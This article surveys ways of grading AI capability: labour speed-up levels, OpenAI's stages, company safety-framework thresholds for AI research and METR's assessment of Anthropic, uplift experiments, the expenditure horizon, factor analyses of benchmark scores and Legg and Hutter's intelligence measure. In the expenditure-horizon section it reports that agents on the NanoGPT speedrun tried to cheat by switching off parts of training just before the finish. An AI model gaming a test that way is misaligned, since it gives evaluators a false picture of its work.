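The first two levels are "3x AI" and "10x AI". The third is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. The fourth is AI far beyond people at nearly everything. The last two levels don't use a multiplier, which becomes less helpful once human labour is obsolete.

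Making labour five times as fast speeds up research by less than that, because experiments still take time to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them human work and five spent waiting for experiments to run on the company's computers. If the human work goes five times as fast, it takes one week and the whole project takes six, which is about 1.7 times as fast as before.

The author estimates the effect on AI progress as a whole with a rough formula. It assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and the rest from other sources, mainly more computing power. If L is the labour speed-up and c is the share of the gain that limited computing power cancels out, then

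overall speed-up = 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1)(1 − c)) + 3/5.

For L = 5, this gives:

| Share of the gain lost (c) | Software research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 times as fast | 2.6 times as fast |
| 25% | 4 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| 50% | 3 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |

The author guesses that the loss for a 3x AI is about 25% and expects it to grow as labour gets faster. The author also considers the square root of the labour speed-up a reasonable starting point. For a 5x AI, that would make software research 2.2 times as fast and overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Because of this uncertainty, the author bases the levels on labour, so two people can agree that a system is a 5x AI even if they disagree about how much a shortage of computers slows research.

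Labour speed-up itself is hard to infer from a speed-up on one kind of work. METR (2026) uses this formula for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the researcher's overall speed-up, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity σ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. If coding took half the researcher's time and is now five times as fast, U is 1.7 when research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), but 3 when σ = 2. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tries a range.

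A commenter on the post pointed out that the definition of labour speed-up might already count a fairly modest model, such as GPT-4.1, as more than a 2x AI. Companies train reasoning models partly by having other models generate and judge the training data, and without that help the method might not work at all, even with employees who think twice as fast. The author replied that only work that employees do or would typically do should count, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. The narrower definition can also set the level too low, because an AI might be mediocre at the employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerates sharply.

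### OpenAI's five stages

In 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was using five levels internally to track its progress towards human-level AI:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation | Hold an intelligent conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Act for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new inventions |
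| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

The label "human-level" does not fit the upper levels, since no single person can do the work of a large organisation. It is doubtful even at level 2, because a machine that reasons as well as someone with a doctorate would also be much faster and know many more subjects. The names also describe different uses of AI and do not establish that each use requires the one before it.

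Experience with people suggests that reaching a higher level often doesn't require reaching the ones below it. Many people without doctorates work independently for days, so level 3 does not require level 2. A grocery shop or a taxi firm can run without anyone inventing anything, so an AI could do the work of some organisations without reaching level 4. An AI could also innovate without acting independently for long. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has found new algorithms by proposing programs inside a fixed loop in which other software scores each attempt. The five stages therefore don't meet the third requirement, a real order among the levels, though they may be a fair guess at the order in which products would appear.

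### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also use effects to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks specify capability thresholds in advance, and reaching one triggers extra precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold concerns an effect on what people could do, but evaluators cannot let them try, so the evidence has to be indirect. The policy's "AI Safety Level" standards, such as ASL-3, are levels of protection, not capability, and the thresholds determine which standard a model needs.

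Anthropic's policy now has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for high-stakes sabotage by models and for automated R&D. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". All three companies have thresholds for AI research:

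| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | AI doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost |
| OpenAI (2025), High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI (2025), Critical | AI research is fully automatic, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
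| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

Most of these thresholds are set relative to the company's own staff or past. The same model could therefore cross a threshold at a company with slow researchers but not at one with fast researchers.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

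In May 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. It would reach "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, a measure of overall progress. Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test was fairly clear, but it could only rule the thresholds out. A model that could do these tasks might still be far below either threshold, so Anthropic would then have to assess the model against the thresholds directly.

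Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. The wording of the threshold does not settle whether that result means the model has reached it.

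Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. The difference is large, because on the LessWrong formula, with a 25% loss, doubling research labour makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast.

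*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the later wording. A doubling counts if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. A model can also reach the level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

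METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result was that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported.

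Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

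The figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two rates of increase, so it also depends on the index being an interval scale. If the index is only ordinal, stretching its upper end could change the figure to 1.5 or 3.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. So the threshold was no longer strictly a level of any one system.

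A good reason to allow expectations is that benchmark scores rise only after the research behind the improvement is finished, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But a forecast is harder for others to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed along with its wording. In 2025, reaching AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 security standard and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in a separate public roadmap. Two announcements made a year apart that a model has crossed "the AI research threshold" could therefore mean different things.

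### Measuring uplift by experiment

METR's investigation also found that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

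People may be poor judges of their own productivity, and limited computing power may cancel much of the gain. Another possible reason is that AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR distinguishes uplift (the improvement that comes from using AI) on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. Suppose an analyst used to spend seven hours a day on analysis and one hour drawing a chart, and AI makes only the charts ten times as fast. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. But because charts are now quick to make, the analyst switches to four hours of analysis and four hours of charts, and draws 40 charts a day. Without AI, the new day's work would take 44 hours, a speed-up of 5.5. The analyst could honestly report either figure, and the extra charts may be worth very little.

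A randomised experiment doesn't rely on people's own estimates, but the obvious design, comparing people with and without AI, has become difficult to run. METR's first such trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial underestimates the speed-up. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time they spent on each task.

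*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, discusses an alternative in which everyone gets AI, and people who use one model are compared with people who use its successor. METR piloted this design in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

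Because everyone had the same task, participants could not switch to work that suited their model. Random assignment also prevented the better researchers from systematically choosing the better model. But the result is for a single task with an obvious numerical goal, and 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another. That figure is consistent with Opus 4.6 making people twice as fast as they would be without AI, or making no difference at all.

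### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for AI that works alone, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets but run out of useful ideas sooner. An invented example, in which people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, shows how the measure works:

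| Budget | Human improvement | Agent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, which means a company would gain more from the agent on a smaller budget and more from a person on a larger one. Unlike METR's time horizon, which counts each attempt as a success or a failure, this measure credits partial progress. It also makes the budget explicit, including the cost of computing for experiments.

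METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that cutting the time by a further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then had AI agents work on a version of the code from March 2026, and each run cost more than $10,000.

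The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so it had come only from random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR had not tested models released shortly afterwards, such as Fable 5, which would probably do better.

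An agent's expenditure horizon can change even if the agent stays the same. In the invented example, halving human wages would reduce the horizon from $3,000 to about $1,300. The horizon would rise if a more economical harness ran fewer experiments, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. An agent that did not fall behind people at any budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that many definitions would count this as full automation if it became true across AI research.

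### Effects and the four requirements

METR's two experiments come closest to a written test. Each has a fixed task, a numerical result and a procedure that another team could repeat, although neither yet divides its results into levels. The company thresholds are levels, but words such as "plausible" and "substantial" leave much to the assessor's judgment. After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold, but an estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is consistent with it having crossed the threshold or not. Assessors may also agree on how much progress has sped up but disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

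Speed-ups can be ranked, and because they are ratios of times, it is meaningful to say that one is twice as large as another. But which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the budget. If one agent finds a 1% improvement after spending $500 and then nothing more, while another finds nothing until it has spent $2,000 and then finds a 2% improvement, the first is better with a budget of $1,000 and the second with $5,000.

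Prediction is difficult because an effect measured in one place may not carry over to another. For example, two companies might have projects that take ten weeks without a 5x AI, which makes everything except waiting for experiments five times as fast. The first company spends five of those weeks waiting, so its research becomes 1.7 times as fast. The second has more computers and waits only one week, so its research becomes 3.6 times as fast. The LessWrong definition deals with part of this problem by leaving out computing limits and fixing the budget and the time for adjustment. But no company has a comparison group of employees still using the AI of January 2023, so an evaluator can only estimate the level.

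## The case that capabilities do not form one ladder

Research speed-ups, time horizons and the Levels of AGI scale each rank AI systems in a single order. Sceptics object that capability has several dimensions. If so, most pairs of systems cannot be ranked until someone decides how much each dimension counts.

### Two profiles with no fixed order

Suppose an evaluator grades two systems from 0 to 5 on reasoning, perception and planning. System A gets (4, 2, 3) and system B gets (3, 4, 3), so A reasons better, B perceives better, and they plan equally well. To rank them, the evaluator can take a weighted average with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The difference between the two averages is

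A − B = w₁ − 2w₂,

so A comes out ahead only if reasoning counts more than twice as much as perception.

| Weights (reasoning, perception, planning) | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3.0 | 3.3 | B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 3.4 | 3.2 | A |

A law firm might reasonably choose the second set of weights, and a warehouse the first. Averaging also treats a step in reasoning as worth a fixed number of steps in perception, but the grades are only ordinal. Reasoning grades 4 and 5 could just as well be numbered 6 and 7, which would raise A's equally weighted average to 3.7 and put A ahead of B.

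Some comparisons need no weights. A third system with the profile (4, 4, 3) is at least as good as A and B at everything and better than each at something, so it ranks above both under any positive weights and any renumbering that keeps the order of the grades. Comparisons like this produce only a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others, such as A and B, whereas a single ladder would have to rank every pair.

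### How often one system leads on everything

If capability has ten independent dimensions and there are no ties, system A has an even chance of leading system B on each dimension. The chance that A leads on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and B has the same chance. One system therefore leads on every dimension in about 0.2% of pairs, and the other 99.8% can be ranked only by weighting the dimensions.

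Correlation between the dimensions raises that figure, because a system that leads on one dimension is more likely to lead on the others. The table assumes normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair of dimensions.

| Correlation | Pairs in which one system leads on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 1 | 100% |

The figure for a correlation of 0.5 is exactly 2/11. A's lead on each dimension is then the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that dimension, both equally variable. A leads on all ten dimensions if the shared part outweighs the worst of the specific parts. This has a probability of 1/11, because it is equivalent to a particular one of eleven numbers drawn from the same distribution being the largest. B is equally likely to lead on all ten.

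These figures are averages over all pairs of systems, and the result for any one pair depends heavily on the gap between the two. With a correlation of 0.8, a system two standard deviations ahead on the shared part leads on all ten dimensions 98% of the time, while a system half a standard deviation ahead does so only 6% of the time. A single ladder may therefore be able to rank models released years apart but not the close rivals that a buyer is choosing between. How well it works also depends on how strongly capabilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

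### The general factor in AI test scores

Psychologists faced the same question about people. In 1904, Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single hidden variable, g, explains this. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such variables. Its basic model is

x = Lf + e,

where x is a list of one test-taker's scores, f is that test-taker's standing on a few hidden factors, L records how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

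Early studies found different numbers of factors behind language models' test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text, together explained 82% of the variation. But with so few models, the statistical fit was poor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 591 models and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors, based on theories of human ability, underneath a general one. That structure failed, and they settled on a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people.

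Studies of more recent models also find a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot with 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12. Among these, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the standard test for the number of factors kept only one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Both studies used the same company's leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data came from separate sources.

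Zhu also tested whether the extra factors improve prediction. Zhu hid, in turn, each of the four benchmarks that represent paid professional work or tool use, and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, once with one factor and once with three. Under the linear methods that fitted best, using three factors reduced squared error by only about 4% of the variance of the scores. Under methods based on decision trees, one factor did better than three. The four benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

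These results count against the view that capabilities are nearly independent. But they do not establish a complete ladder, because more than half of all pairs in the simple model above still have no ranking at a correlation of about 0.8.

How unified capabilities appear also depends on the test. *BenchScope* (2026) looked for components within single coding benchmarks. The largest component explained 50.5% of the variation on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The next component on BigCodeBench separated models specialised for code from general ones.

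### Why a common factor need not be one capacity

Newer language models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that spans many years will show high correlations between skills even if nothing else connects them. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet read better, because foot size and reading ability both increase with age. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

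Removing the effect of release date weakens the general factor but does not eliminate it. In Zhu's data, its share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it fell from 90% to 77% among 19 models scored on five benchmarks. Krakauer also reports that the largest component's share dropped from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure is based on four models, too few to establish a trend towards specialisation.

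Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of openly available models. Subtracting the performance expected from a model's number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A conventional analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, which Kearns regards as largely a proxy for size. In Kearns's model, which includes size, two factors had 41% and 36%. But a version that left size out and only stretched the score scale near its ends gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore seems to have depended at least as much on the choice of scale as on leaving out size.

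The general factor may still be real despite this evidence. Larger and newer models may score better across tests because they have more of some general capacity. If so, removing the effect of size or date also removes part of what an evaluator wants to measure. Zhu makes this point about dates, noting that later models benefit from better data and methods.

Shared training data provides another explanation. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies improve their models with known benchmarks in mind. In 1916, Thomson proposed a theory of human abilities that shows how overlap can produce a general factor without any general capacity. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis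 would find a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and note that many are modified copies of a few base models. Counting each copy as an independent model makes the results look more certain than they are and biases them towards the most copied families. They favour one of six possible structures, which has a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models grow, their scores can rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

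Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the dispute as one between two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them.

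In Epoch AI's data, a general component captured about half the variation in models' results. A second, weaker component combined good results on agent tasks with poor results on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents at the time and suggests that work on one ability did not fully carry over to the others. However, the second component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

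In the deep world, a model's level on a ladder built on the general factor should predict its results on a new kind of task, but in the contingent world, the level summarises what developers have chosen to work on and could stop being informative as soon as one of them specialises. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, though outsiders rarely know what training data contained. In a roughly similar test, Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern puzzle, had almost no correlation (0.09) with models' average on standard benchmarks. But they tested at most ten models, and their three cognitive tests taken together had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average.

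### Uneven capability within one dimension

Capability is often "jagged", meaning that a system fails at some tasks but succeeds at very similar ones. This is a problem even for a profile that replaces the single ladder with several dimensions, because the profile still assumes that a system that can do hard tasks of some kind can also do easier ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other forms of jaggedness from recent research, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and models whose accuracy falls when they reason for longer.

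In one test by Haznitrama and colleagues, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a text description, although the text added no new information. The format made no significant difference to people's scores. An evaluator would have assigned GPT-5 very different levels of the same ability depending on which format they used.

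Ability can also be uneven across levels, since a system can make progress on a higher level without having fully mastered the one below. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a small artificial task with two layers. A network has to calculate some sums, then use one of them and information from earlier rounds to predict what comes next. Learning the second layer gave the network a patchy grasp of the first, which explained some of its failures on the second.

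A model's odds of success across many tasks of a certain difficulty can be a poor guide to how it will do on any one of them. In METR's data, models passed some tasks of a given length every time and failed others every time, so a user who cannot tell which tasks are which has to check everything. Defenders of levels can answer that people are uneven too, and that a level only has to give the odds across the whole group of tasks. This answer is fair if failures are scattered at random, but in METR's data they were not.

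### Whether any benchmark can measure general capability

Some critics doubt that a benchmark could measure general capability even in principle, because general capability covers an open-ended range of tasks and a benchmark is a finite set that someone chose. Factor analysis has the same problem, since it can only find what the chosen tests have in common. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their 12 tests covered spatial ability, which may have inflated their general factor. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes mostly from text-based tests.

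Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that no single type of intelligence can do everything, because abilities can be in tension. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. The 2023 data from Burnell and colleagues show some sign of such a trade-off. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Still, nearly all the correlations between benchmarks in later studies are positive, so such trade-offs have not stopped models from improving at most tested tasks together.

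A more modest criticism is that there is rarely good evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Kearns traces this concern partly to a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 53% came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. According to Kearns, good evidence would show that scores on two mathematics tests correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise there is no reason to say that the tests measure mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

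High correlations between benchmarks support a single ladder, and they also make it harder to justify profiles of separate capabilities. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The categories therefore reflect a difference, but a small one. A sceptic who rejects a single score because capability has many dimensions still has to show that the dimensions can be told apart.

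### Profiles, stated weights and indexes for trends

Despite these objections, systems can still be graded in several ways. One is to compare a system's whole profile with a job's demands, as ADeLe does with test items. If a job needs at least (3, 3, 3), system B qualifies and system A does not, because A's perception is only 2. If it needs (4, 1, 2), A qualifies and B does not. Neither decision requires weighting the dimensions. However, a long profile can suggest more detail than the tests support, particularly when its dimensions can barely be separated in the data.

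Someone who needs a ranking can state the weights and show how much the result depends on them. For A and B, a buyer only has to decide whether reasoning matters more than twice as much as perception. Two buyers can reach different rankings without either being wrong. A regulator has a harder task because one threshold has to serve everyone, so the choice of weights becomes a policy decision as well as a technical one.

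A single index is easiest to defend as a measure of trends. Models released several years apart usually differ so much that almost any weighting of the benchmarks ranks them in the same order, and averaging many benchmarks smooths out the peculiarities of each. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that equal steps on such an index, like equal steps in IQ, need not be equal gains. An index also can't settle which of two models with nearly equal scores is better for a particular job.

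## Whether "intelligence" is the right name for what is graded

People often use the word "intelligence" for whatever a single index of AI capability measures. But researchers define the word in incompatible ways, and the ranking of two systems can reverse when an evaluator switches definitions. Much of the dispute concerns one very broad definition, which seems to cover everything that helps a system succeed.

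### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts in response to what it observes. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

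| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
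| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose the coins are fair and a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5, while one that always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25.

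The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Raising V by 0.001 in the first therefore adds slightly more to the total than raising it from 0 to 1 in the second. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments of up to 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex.

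Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time.

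Even without exact scores, the formula ranks some agents clearly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions tend to bring a reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

The ranking of other agents can depend on the "reference machine", which runs the programs used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. However, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed reference machines that give nearly all the weight to an environment in which an agent that departs from one favoured policy gets no further reward. That policy can be to do nothing,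 in which case an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they knew of no successful way to single out a natural one. Choosing a reference machine is therefore like choosing how much weight to give reasoning and perception in an ordinary average.

### The legs objection

The LessWrong post on the four-level scheme of cognition argues that Legg and Hutter's phrase describes competence rather than intelligence. Most agents would achieve fewer goals in many environments if they lost their legs, even if their thinking stayed the same, but it would be odd to say the loss had made them less intelligent.

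The same author thinks the broad definition leads some people to misjudge companies as existing examples of superintelligence, because a company can achieve far more than any individual. A company also has offices, money and the labour of thousands of people, so its success doesn't prove that it thinks better until someone has allowed for these.

### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

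According to Patel, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

The example of Stalin is an incomplete objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments. Stalin's record comes from one, and nobody knows how he would have done as a shipwrecked sailor or a student of mathematics. But the example does show the problem with inferring intelligence from how much someone has achieved.

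The definition also matters for predictions about AI. The claim that more intelligent AI will be more powerful is true by definition if intelligence includes power, but could be false if the two are separate. Patel thinks the way AI systems are now becoming smarter, through training on valuable tasks such as coding, is not strongly correlated with power. A reader argued in reply that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, and that thousands of copies could pursue the same goals together. Patel gives no data on the correlation. Even if it is weak among people, that might be because people differ little in intelligence, so it provides little evidence about systems far outside the human range.

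### Holding the interface fixed

The best reply to both objections is to give the agents the same interface before comparing them. Suppose an evaluator could find out how many of ten political aims each of two people would achieve in two positions:

| | As head of government | As a private citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 7 | 1 |
| Person B | 9 | 2 |

Suppose A governs and B does not, and A achieves seven aims while B achieves two. A is more powerful, but B would achieve more than A if both were in the same position, whether governing or not, so B comes out ahead in a fair comparison.

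Legg and Hutter do not make this reply, but their formula supports it. The agent π is only a rule for choosing actions, and the possible actions and observations are the same for every agent. Legs belong to the environment, because they determine what happens after the agent chooses "walk". The sum covers environments in which that action moves the agent and environments in which it does not, so an accident that removes the legs leaves the score unchanged. The formula is therefore closer to a measure of general capability than of competence. Legg and Hutter quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who explicitly restricts intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

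The reply works well for legs, but what counts as the interface is less clear in other cases. A ruler's advisers are part of the interface because they carry out orders, but they also do some of the ruler's thinking. The same question arises for a company's employees and for a harness that saves a language model's notes.

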